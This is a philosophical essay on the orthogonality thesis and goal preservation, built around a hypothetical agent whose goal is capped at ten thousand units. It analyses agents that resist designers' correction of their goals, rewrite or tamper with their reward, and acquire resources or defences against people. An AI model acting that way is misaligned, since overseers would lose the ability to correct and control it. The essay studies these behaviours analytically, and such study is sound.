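Armstrong starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. We can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, so there could be one AIXI for making paperclips and another for feeding people. But no computer could run AIXI, and its computable variants need enormous resources. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent like AIXI designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the agent's goal as effectively as possible.

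Armstrong then lists what anyone who denies this must believe. Some goal would have to be so ill-suited to intelligence that a whole human society could not build an effective machine to pursue it, even with a million years, huge resources and every motive to succeed. The society could not effectively pursue the goal itself either, however much its members wanted to. This is very hard to believe, since people pursue strange ends competently whenever someone pays or threatens them. As he points out, threatening a person with a gun changes what they work at but not how clever they are.

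Armstrong argues against the view that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. He imagines an oracle, a machine that accurately predicts the consequences of actions. Engineers could connect it to a less capable machine with any goal they liked, which would use the oracle's predictions to choose its actions. Anyone who thinks this combination is impossible has to explain why only agents with certain purposes could have good predictions. Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, which suggests that greater skill doesn't by itself change a machine's goal.

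Arbital makes a similar point by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips for them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either. We can adapt the example to a capped goal. If the aliens paid for only the first ten thousand paperclips, people would know what to do, since they fill orders of a fixed size all the time.

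Armstrong accepts that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on the Arbital article, thought that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high. According to the article, he takes seriously the idea that only some goals could stay stable in a powerful real system, perhaps because training can properly supervise only goals about the system's own sensory data. If so, the maker of units might keep the number ten thousand in its goal but end up wanting its counter to show that number, rather than wanting to make that many units.

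### What follows for a capped agent

If Armstrong is right, a superintelligence with the goal U(n) = min(n, 10,000) could exist, and so could one with a cap of 9,999, a cap of a million, or no cap at all. Because the argument applies equally to all of these goals, it cannot justify any one of them. The Arbital article stresses that the thesis describes the space of possible designs and is not meant to endorse paperclips.

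The thesis doesn't make a capped agent likely either. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. He did think simple goals would be easier to build in than human values. But he wrote that in 2012, and the strongest systems today acquire whatever goals they have in training, not from a formula a programmer types in.

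Suppose engineers train a system with a reward of min(n, 10,000), where n is the number of units it makes, and it never makes more than 3,000 in a training run. Below the cap, min(n, 10,000) equals n, so the system receives the same rewards as it would without a cap, and nothing in its training distinguishes the capped goal from the uncapped one. To teach the cap, the engineers would have to include runs that went past 10,000 units, and even then the system might not learn it.

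Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks current training methods give some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, the system can become excellent at maximising more or less any reward its trainers specify. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to score highly by moving in circles indefinitely, and they do so very competently. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn all the abilities a superintelligence would need from such a wide variety of rewards.

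Even if training did produce a capped agent, its cap might not last. Armstrong claims only that agents with certain combinations of goal and intelligence can exist, and deliberately sets aside how agents change over time. Arbital warns that some agents' apparent goals may shift as they become more intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goals, which would include the goal the agent started with.

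### A general intelligence that could question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that AI threatens human survival. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is plausible if superintelligence is like human intelligence, only much greater, but human intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence is skill at reaching goals that someone else has set.

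The obvious repair is to use "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at reaching given goals. Müller and Cannon reply that a chess program with only this skill knows nothing beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that other things, such as its electricity supply or its opponents' psychology, affect whether it wins. They ask why an AI that could realise this would not also realise that it could question the goal of winning. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They call the line between such thoughts arbitrary. Similarly, an AI that makes units and can predict the steel market should be able to notice that nothing favours making ten thousand over ten thousand and one.

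Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, but in their example she never asks whether to win the war, so she is still reasoning about means, on a larger scale. An agent whose goal is capped at ten thousand units could likewise abandon a factory or a whole design for one that would reach that number more reliably. People do sometimes revise their deepest goals, and this is better evidence for Müller and Cannon's view. They suggest that a human brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up.

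### Häggström's answers

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a general intelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They think all four conflict with what we know about people. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) responds to each of the four in turn.

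He argues that a superintelligence would be able to think about its goals, because by definition it surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking, including this one. He also argues that it could not revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because in AI theory an agent's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Häggström leaves open how often the AI would reflect on its final goal. It would certainly think hard about instrumental goals, since choosing them well is part of being intelligent. People step back from their lives more than other animals do, but Häggström calls it a wild extrapolation to conclude that cleverer beings would do so even more. He says that how often the AI reflects on its final goal may depend on how people design it.

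Häggström's main claim is that a superintelligence would rarely revise its final goal, even if it reflected on it, because it would judge any alternative by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose the goal that led to more paperclips. This is the idea behind goal preservation. Häggström allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it came across unless the maximiser adopted its goal, and promise a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The maximiser would agree. A capped agent would accept a much smaller offer, since ten thousand guaranteed units would be worth as much to it as the mountain.

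The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that protecting ecosystems was better, by some deeper standard, than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never simply been paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This answer has the fault that Korsgaard found in the view that people's ends are whatever they pursue. If giving up a goal proves that the agent never really had it, then agents keep their final goals by definition, and the claim that they keep them predicts nothing. That doesn't help someone who relies on the limit of ten thousand and wants to know whether the agent will exceed it next year. Häggström concedes that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

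He has a better reply to the list of thoughts that the Go program apparently can't have. An AI may be able to consider a proposition without accepting it, and greater intelligence can make it less likely to accept some propositions. Clever people, for example, are less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, so on this account the program rejects the claim because it understands it.

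This works only if there is no sense of "better" that binds every agent. Häggström admits that a superintelligence would probably give up its paperclips if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. But even if it were true, it might not affect the choice of a numerical limit. He notes that an objective morality could leave some choices to arbitrary tie-breakers, so different superintelligences might settle on different goals. Even if turning people into paperclips is objectively wrong, it doesn't follow that a harmless factory should stop at ten thousand units rather than nine thousand.

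### Knowing what is right without wanting it

Dung argues that a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in the world without being moral, because the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it normally has no instrumental reason to adopt the goals it recognises as right, since it would then make fewer paperclips. Similarly, the maker of units could work out that its designers chose the limit of ten thousand for no good reason and still keep to it. People often know that their loyalty to a football club is an accident of where they were born, and most remain loyal.

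Evidence from humans on whether intelligence and morality go together is mixed. Armstrong points out that eminent scientists have ranged ethically from the humanitarian Darwin to Philipp Lenard, a physicist who supported the Nazis. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If Railton is right, a superintelligence would probably have moral abilities, but Dung replies that having these abilities doesn't mean wanting to use them.

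A remaining difficulty is that people do change their final goals. Dung suggests that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But this would make a mother's devotion to her children a means to something like eating or breathing. More plausibly, he also suggests that training may fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning, whereas people's goals and reasoning may be connected.

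Some philosophers, called moral internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby moved to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the existence of moral facts. Dung argues that these two views together don't guarantee a moral superintelligence. Internalists already say that a person who discusses morality brilliantly but is unmoved by it isn't making sincere moral judgements, and they could say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone. Internalism also doesn't seem to apply to a harmless cap, because the belief that a number is arbitrary is not a moral judgement.

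Dung thinks critics would have to show that certain problem-solving abilities require certain final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closest. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and that the paperclip scenario is therefore highly unrealistic. The same may not be true of machines that people train. But if a capable machine did need many values, a limit on its goal would be less secure, because the limit might conflict with its other values.

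### Goals that change as the agent learns

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal as that understanding develops. One of his arguments is that the AI may have to reinterpret what its goal means. Suppose a superintelligence has used up all the paper and all the people to make paperclips. It must then decide whether an object that can never clip anything is still a paperclip, and nobody can predict what it will conclude. Totschnig thinks precise technical language only postpones the problem. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second, and so depends on physical theories that might turn out to be wrong. Anyone asked today to pursue a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what the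 people who set it would have wanted.

No discovery in physics would change the number ten thousand, but the cap also depends on what the agent counts as a unit. If the agent decides that a unit that breaks after a week was never really a unit, it will make replacements. If it decides that simulated units count, it may stop before using any steel. The limit would still be ten thousand in both cases, but for people who wanted it for safety, a change in what the agent counted could matter as much as a change in the number.

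But new definitions needn't have such large effects. Scientists now define the metre by the speed of light rather than by the metal bar in Paris, but they chose the new definition to keep the metre as close to its old length as they could. An agent that wanted to keep its goal could redefine a unit just as carefully.

Totschnig's other argument is that a general AI would know that a goal has force only if it serves some higher value, and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. He considers this argument incontrovertible. It applies directly to a limit of ten thousand paperclips, since it is hard to think of a value that this limit would serve and a limit of ten thousand and one would not.

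A Humean would deny that a goal needs a higher value to justify it, and an AI can't know that it does if the claim is false. Hume argued that people want some things for their own sake, and Hubin that ultimate ends can give reasons without having grounds themselves. If higher values also need something above them, the demand for justification never ends. If they don't, Totschnig needs to explain why making ten thousand units couldn't be one of the agent's values. He also says he has shown elsewhere that an AI would change its original goal on any of four main views about where values come from. One of these is subjectivism, on which values come from the agent's own will, and it is hard to see why an agent whose will was already set on ten thousand units would look for something else.

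### Goals too complicated to write down

Petersen agrees with Hume that it is puzzling how anyone could learn a final goal. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen still counted this among the main philosophical problems with teaching AI systems human values.

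Yet Petersen thinks that a superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to learn it, because nobody could write the whole goal down in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples or twenty-nanometre paperclips count. He proposes that an agent can fill in a vague goal by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks this demand for coherence is substantial enough to guide the agent's reasoning, but too formal to be a further goal.

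Petersen then argues that this kind of reasoning leads towards ethics. A program can copy and divide itself, so it would see no sharp line between its own future self and a separate successor that shared its goals. Likewise, it would see its designers as predecessors whose aims it had inherited. It would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. It would then take account of other people's goals, since there is no sharp line between those and the designers' goals either. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He concedes that his argument may not apply to goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as maximising the number of objects of an exact alloy, shape and size.

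A number is about as simple as any part of a goal can be, so the agent doesn't need to learn it. Coherence alone would give the maker of units no reason to prefer 10,000 to 10,001, because both fit equally well with everything else it believes. But Petersen's point about designers could affect the number. Suppose again that they chose 10,000 because of a faulty sales forecast, when customers wanted only 6,000. An agent that just followed its formula would make 10,000 units, but one that saw its goal as a continuation of its designers' aims would notice their mistake and make 6,000. By the same reasoning, it might exceed 10,000 if it decided they would have wanted more. But if they chose the number only because they wanted the agent to stop somewhere, respecting their aims would mean keeping to the limit, even though a different number would have served them just as well.

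## Gandhi and the murder pill: whether having a goal gives an agent reason to keep it

Even if a superintelligence with a limit of ten thousand could exist, it might not keep the limit, because an agent that can rewrite its own program may be able to rewrite its goal. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent would normally leave its goal alone. In his example, someone offers Mahatma Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that if he takes it he will commit murders. He would be content with the murders after taking the pill, but he has to decide beforehand, when he doesn't want anyone murdered, so he refuses.

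Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out to formalise this early argument. Bostrom applies the idea only to final goals, since an agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people fill in their tax returns without feeling any urge to. He also thinks that keeping its goal may matter more to a program than surviving, because a program can copy itself. If the maker of units had to shut down after 4,000 units, a successor that wanted to make the other 6,000 would serve its goal just as well.

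The argument doesn't depend on whether the goal is good. A contented murderer would refuse a pill that made him gentle, for the same reason Gandhi refuses his. If the argument works, an agent can agree that the limit on its goal is arbitrary and still have a reason to protect it.

### Two ways to score the future

Omohundro and Bostrom assume that an agent judges its future by the goal it has now. Let n<sub>t</sub> be the number of units that exist at the end of day t, U<sub>0</sub> the agent's present utility function, and U<sub>t</sub> whatever utility function it has on day t. The agent might choose the plan with the highest total of

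U<sub>0</sub>(n<sub>1</sub>) + U<sub>0</sub>(n<sub>2</sub>) + U<sub>0</sub>(n<sub>3</sub>) + …

or the plan with the highest total of

U<sub>1</sub>(n<sub>1</sub>) + U<sub>2</sub>(n<sub>2</sub>) + U<sub>3</sub>(n<sub>3</sub>) + …

The upper line is the present-goal formula, and the lower line is the goal-of-the-day formula.

Suppose the maker of units has the utility function min(n, 10,000), has made 4,000 units so far and makes 1,000 more each day. It then finds a command that would replace its utility function with one that gives 10,000 every day, however many units there are. If it ran the command, it would have no reason to work, so assume it would stop.

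If the agent keeps its goal for the next six days, it will have 5,000 units on the first day and 10,000 on the last, and both formulas give a total of 45,000. If it uses the command to rewrite its goal, the count stays at 4,000. The present-goal formula then gives 6 × 4,000 = 24,000, so an agent using that formula keeps its goal. The goal-of-the-day formula gives 6 × 10,000 = 60,000, so an agent using that one rewrites its goal and stops work.

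Gandhi reasons by the present-goal formula. Under the other formula, he would ask how well his later life would suit his later tastes, and a murderer who was easily satisfied might score very highly. The two formulas give different totals only if the goal changes, so watching an agent do its ordinary work would not reveal which one it used.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues proved what agents of both kinds would do, and added a third kind that misunderstands its own situation. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and can also choose its utility function for the next step. Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's powers by letting it make any change at any time.

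They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Its designers expect it to look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that allows it to type a command setting its utility to 1 for ever. What it does next depends on how it values the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent uses the goal-of-the-day formula, so it types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy scores higher by its own reckoning. Afterwards it can play badly or not at all. In the worst case, they suggest, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people might find it hard to stop.
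- A *realistic* agent uses the present-goal formula and foresees that its later self will act on whatever goal it then has. It can see that a self with a guaranteed score would have no reason to win at chess, so it doesn't type the command.
- An *ignorant* agent also judges by its present goal, but assumes that it will go on choosing its actions in the same way whatever it does to itself. In the example of the units, it would expect a total of 45,000 with or without the command. Since it is indifferent, it may wreck its goal or damage its own circuits by accident.

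Bill Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent that looks ahead in this way will not change its utility function if it rewrites itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. They showed that even if a realistic agent breaks ties at random, every policy it switches to will do as well by the original utility function as the policy it started with, in the situations that actually arise.

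This protection is a problem for designers who want to correct a mistake in the original goal, because Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist. Their theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with what it observes. The chess player might keep its goal and alter the program that awards the points, just as a maker of units that really cared about its counter might tamper with it.

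The theorem implies that an agent has reason to protect its score under its current utility function, but not necessarily to keep that function. Suppose an agent's goal is min(n, 10,000), where n is the number of units it makes, and someone offers to replace it with the unlimited goal n. The new agent would make the first 10,000 units and continue, which is as good as stopping there under the old utility function. A realistic agent with a cap therefore has no reason to keep it, unless it expects the unlimited agent to risk the first 10,000 units to make more, for example by giving up 9,000 certain units for a coin toss that yields 20,000 or none.

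The capped agent would object to a lower cap, though. If its designers tried to correct the cap to the 6,000 that customers wanted, they would be taking 4,000 units away from it. An agent with a two-sided target would resist a change in either direction. So goal preservation does little for people who chose a cap to keep an agent modest, because it gives the agent a reason to resist lowering the cap and often no reason to resist removing it.

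### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Their argument depends on distinguishing *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing those ends for reasons. An agent that chose its ends for reasons could have a reason to give one up. But Southan and colleagues point out that Bostrom and others who expect agents to preserve their goals are concerned with means-rationality. They argue that means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals either.

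In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that her desire will vanish overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half finished.

It is hard to say when Marian was irrational. On the first day she wanted a blue wall and was painting it. On the second day she did nothing to make the wall blue, but she no longer wanted a blue wall, and means-rationality doesn't require people to take the means to ends they don't have. She never failed to pursue a goal while she had it. Southan and colleagues call this difficulty the timing problem.

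They claim that an agent that dropped its goal would break no rule about means. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, or that keeping one can be rational, and they do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

Gandhi's case can make this harder to accept than it should be, because he thinks murder is wrong and so may have a moral reason not to become someone who would commit it. The argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to agents with no moral beliefs, so a stamp collector is a fairer comparison. If a pill would painlessly end her interest in stamps and leave her just as happy, she might not care whether she took it, and few people would call her irrational if she did. The maker of units may be even freer to give up its goal, since it may have no happiness to lose.

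### Whether keeping a goal is a means to it

Critics answer that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows it won't be unless she presses. Keeping her goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she fails to take that means. If she had poured away the rest of the paint that evening, anyone would call her irrational, even though this would not affect the wall until the next day.

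This reply appeals to the instrumental principle, which applies to attitudes a person has at the same time. Marian breaks it on the first day, so the reply needs no rule about how a person's attitudes at one time should fit with her attitudes at another. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any such rules, and Ferrero's *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (2012) discusses the question.

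Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your ends, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian loses her paint, she'll wake up wanting a blue wall and unable to have one, whereas if she loses her goal, she will never fail at something she is trying to do.

The exception is hard to limit to cases where an agent loses a goal. Suppose that on the first evening Marian drinks a poison that will kill her overnight. She will never fail at a goal while she still has it, because she will have no goals once she is dead. By the same reasoning, means-rationality wouldn't require her to avoid the poison in order to finish the wall. That is hard to believe, since staying alive to finish a job is an ordinary case of taking a means to an end. Southan and colleagues could accept the conclusion and say that people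 have better reasons to avoid poison than finishing a wall. Otherwise they would need to explain why the exception covers losing a goal but not dying.

Their position is stronger when the agent gives up its goal all at once. Many philosophers think a person can satisfy the rule about means either by taking the means or by giving up the end. A woman whose goal is to eat cake whenever anyone offers her some decides on Monday night to abandon that goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never holds the goal while refusing to act on it. Critics say that she still had the goal when she made her decision on Monday, and could foresee that abandoning it would lead to a refusal. The two sides disagree about whether to judge her by Monday's goal, in which case she fails once, or by the goal she has on each day, in which case she never fails.

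Another reply is that Marian may be irrational over the two days as a whole without being irrational at any moment in them. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that people can be irrational in this way. A writer can take one evening off without harming her book, but if she takes every evening off for a year, she won't write it. However, the writer wants to finish her book all year, while Marian stops wanting a blue wall halfway through. Tenenbaum's idea applies to Marian only if a goal she has dropped still counts in judging the whole period, which Southan and colleagues deny.

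Marian probably has a reason to press the button, whether or not she must. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* describes a widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. A man who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up his umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Pressing the button makes a blue wall more likely, so on this view Marian has a reason to press it on the first day. That doesn't mean she is required to, because other reasons can outweigh it. She might prefer to have the second day free, for example. But the maker of units has only one final goal, so it has no competing reason to give that goal up, and having a reason to keep it is nearly the same as being required to.

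### What the Humean can expect of the agent

If Southan and colleagues are right, their argument undermines part of the Humean reply. If practical reason consists only of means-rationality, it doesn't require the agent to give up its cap for lack of a justification, but it doesn't require the agent to keep the cap either. If the agent switched tomorrow to nine thousand units or to growing tulips, a Humean could find no fault. The no-fault claim would survive, but it would apply to every change of goal as well as to the original number, and the persistence claim would lose its support.

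This holds on the goal-of-the-day formula but not on the present-goal formula. On the present-goal formula, an agent that gave up units for tulips would be choosing a plan that is worse by the goal it has when it chooses, and everyone would count that as a failure of means-rationality. So the Humean can say that the agent's goal needs no justification and also that the agent would be irrational to drop it. Even so, the agent has no reason to keep the part of the goal that sets when it loses interest, unless losing that part would put its first 10,000 units at risk.

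The goal-of-the-day formula is a problem for Southan and colleagues because it tells the agent to adopt whichever goal will be easiest to satisfy, rather than merely allowing it to change its goal. They reject this picture, saying that dropping a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, not that an agent gains by it. We could try to capture this by imagining an agent that counts only its failures at goals it has at the time. If it is certain to succeed, it has no preference between keeping its goal and dropping it, because it has no failures either way. But if there is any risk of failure, dropping the goal is better. Another candidate is an agent that looks only one step ahead. If it can make ten units in either of two ways, and one way also turns it into an agent that wants cakes, it has no preference between them. If it looks two steps ahead, it prefers the way that keeps its goal, because an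 agent that wants cakes won't make the next ten units.

People seem to have goals that they are free to drop. Someone doing a crossword on a train wants to finish it, but if her interest fades she doesn't think she has lost anything, and she wouldn't have pressed a button to preserve the goal. It matters to her only while she has it. Gandhi's wish that nobody be murdered is different because it is about the victims, who would die whether or not he still cared. Bostrom has another explanation of why people often let their values drift. They may not know exactly what their final goals are, so what looks like a change of goal can be a change in their beliefs about their goals. This explanation doesn't apply to the maker of units, which can read its own formula.

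A critic could say that an agent using the goal-of-the-day formula never really wanted units, only a high score. This seems right as far as it goes. If wanting units for their own sake includes caring about whether they exist next week, then any agent that wants them uses the present-goal formula. But a Humean can't add that the agent *ought* to care about next week's units. Humeans hold that an agent's ultimate values can't be criticised, and those values include whether it cares about units as such or only while it wants them. So the persistence claim depends on how people built or trained the agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to maximise its utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning, gives it an incentive to rewrite its goal.

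### How likely agents are to protect their goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we should expect of an agent, Sia, if we know nothing about what she wants. He supposes that the strength of her desire for each outcome is random and independent of the others. In one simple case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or she can adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose a. She may also care whether her desires have changed, so there are three outcomes: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with her new ones. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of the first two she prefers, but if she changes them, she can get only the third. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. If all three strengths come from the same distribution, the chance is two in three, because each outcome is equally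 likely to be the one she wants most and two of them involve keeping her desires.

Sia judges the outcomes by her present desires and predicts her later choice from her later desires, so she is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent. We can't infer from Gallow's calculation what a hedonistic agent would do.

Even a realistic agent should sometimes change its goal. In another of Gallow's examples, there are two buttons, and Sia wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing either button makes her want to press the other instead. If she insisted on keeping her present goal, she could never press the left button. Gallow still considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue. He claims only that, in a great many decisions, an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because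 he knows of no natural way to say how likely an agent is to face each kind of decision.

Gallow's result has little bearing on capped goals. He draws the strength of each desire at random from a continuous range, so there is zero chance that Sia values two different outcomes exactly equally. But a capped agent values 10,001 units exactly as much as 20,000. Gallow's argument works because keeping one's desires usually leads to something better by one's own standards, and a capped agent considers no outcome above the cap better than any other.

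Another difficulty is that an agent may not do what would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* against arguments that AI systems will try to seize power, but it also applies to arguments about goals. He says money would help him achieve many of his aims, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent could recognise that protecting its number would help it make units, and still let its designers change the number because it cared more about deferring to them. The five-objective design for safe agents, which ranks deference above the task, is meant to have this effect. But the maker of units, as we have imagined it, has no other values to hold it back, so Thorstad's point is stronger against predictions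 about more complicated systems.

Thorstad also observes that many of these arguments assume that AI agents have goals and optimise for them, roughly as an expected-utility maximiser does, and that this may not be obvious. Everitt and colleagues also assume that agents know which actions would change their goals and that only the agents themselves can change them. An agent that doesn't know an action will alter its goal can't weigh the change by either formula, and an agent whose developers retrain it may have no control over the change.

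## Thirty-two paperclips: whether a limit survives the agent's own planning

A number in an agent's goal may fail to limit what the agent does, even if the Humean reply is correct, nobody interferes with the goal, and the agent does whatever serves it best. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and then check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but as long as no other action had a higher expected utility, the agent would keep checking and acquiring resources to do so.

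### Counting the same paperclips again

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if 32 good paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that it is 99 per cent sure of success when it finishes making them. If each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, its confidence rises to 99.9 per cent, then 99.99 per cent. The first three rounds add 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009 to its expected utility, and every later round adds a smaller but still positive amount.

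The goal keeps its limit of 32 throughout, but that limit applies only to paperclips, not to the steel, electricity or land that the agent uses to make sure it has them. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Such an agent would still have a reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to defend the planet and to work out how best to run it.

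Bostrom's conclusion depends on checking having no downside for the agent. If each round of checks lowered its utility by 0.0005, it would run two rounds and skip the third. But an agent that wants only paperclips doesn't mind using electricity unless its designers make that part of its goal. It might mind the consequences of checking, though. If each round had a one in ten thousand chance of alarming people into destroying the paperclips, the third round would again not be worth running, but this risk would restrain a weak agent more than a strong one. A deadline would help too. If only paperclips that exist at midnight on Friday count, the agent gains nothing by checking them on Saturday, but it could still use many resources before the deadline.

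Thorstad has a related complaint about arguments that AI systems will seek power. Showing that resources are useful to an agent doesn't show how much of them it will try to get. Most people want more money, but hardly any try to take control of the world. Bostrom concludes that an agent will acquire resources without limit only by assuming that doing so has no downside for the agent. The footnote therefore shows what a limited goal permits rather than what agents with limited goals will usually do.

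Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect the worse outcome. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could still spend energy making extra sure the car was red and building defences to stop anyone painting it blue. They don't think having many goals would make an agent safer, because one goal that it never fully satisfies is enough to keep it using resources. People stop wanting oxygen when they have enough, for example, but most would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy. A second goal would give an agent a reason to stop recounting its paperclips, since it could use the electricity for that goal instead, though the second goal might then take up all the resources that the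 first one had.

### Whether the agent would change its own cap

The agent that keeps checking never changes its number, but an agent that can edit its own goal might. Suppose the maker of units has the goal U(n) = min(n, 10,000). It can keep its cap, raise it to 20,000 or lower it to 5,000, and it judges these options by its current goal.

If it keeps the cap, it will order enough steel for 10,000 units, with a 5 per cent chance that a fault will leave it with 9,900. The expected utility is 0.95 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 9,995. If it raises the cap to 20,000, it will build a bigger factory and order more steel, so most faults won't matter. It will make at least 10,000 units with probability 0.999 and 9,900 otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.999 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 9,900 = 9,999.9. If it lowers the cap to 5,000, it will make 5,000 units, for a utility of 5,000.

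The agent therefore raises its cap. The extra units are worth nothing to it, but planning for them makes the first 10,000 more certain. The gain is only 4.9, so a small inconvenience would deter it. It would lose 4,995 if its designers lowered the cap, so it has about a thousand times as much reason to resist a lower cap as to raise the cap itself.

Either of two changes to the goal would reverse the decision to raise the cap. One is a small penalty for surplus units, say 0.001 each. Making 20,000 units would then incur a penalty of 10, more than the 4.9 the agent gains. The other is a two-sided target, U(n) = −|n − 10,000|, under which a surplus counts as a failure. The table shows the expected utility of each option, assuming an agent that aims for 20,000 units makes all of them unless the fault occurs.

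| Option | Simple cap | Cap with a cost of 0.001 per surplus unit | Two-sided target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10,000 | 9,995 | 9,995 | −5 |
| Raise to 20,000 | 9,999.9 | 9,989.9 | −9,990.1 |
| Lower to 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |

The penalty per unit doesn't hold the cap at exactly 10,000. If a cap of 10,200 gave the same reliability as 20,000, the penalty on the surplus would be only 0.2, and the agent would still gain 4.7 by raising the cap. It would accept any cap up to about 14,900 that gave this reliability. The two-sided target is stricter, because raising it by one unit would make the result one unit worse in the 95 per cent of cases where the agent hits its number and one unit better in the other 5 per cent, for an average loss of 0.9.

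An agent with such a penalty also has a reason to keep it, because a successor without it would make thousands of surplus units, which the present agent counts as a loss.

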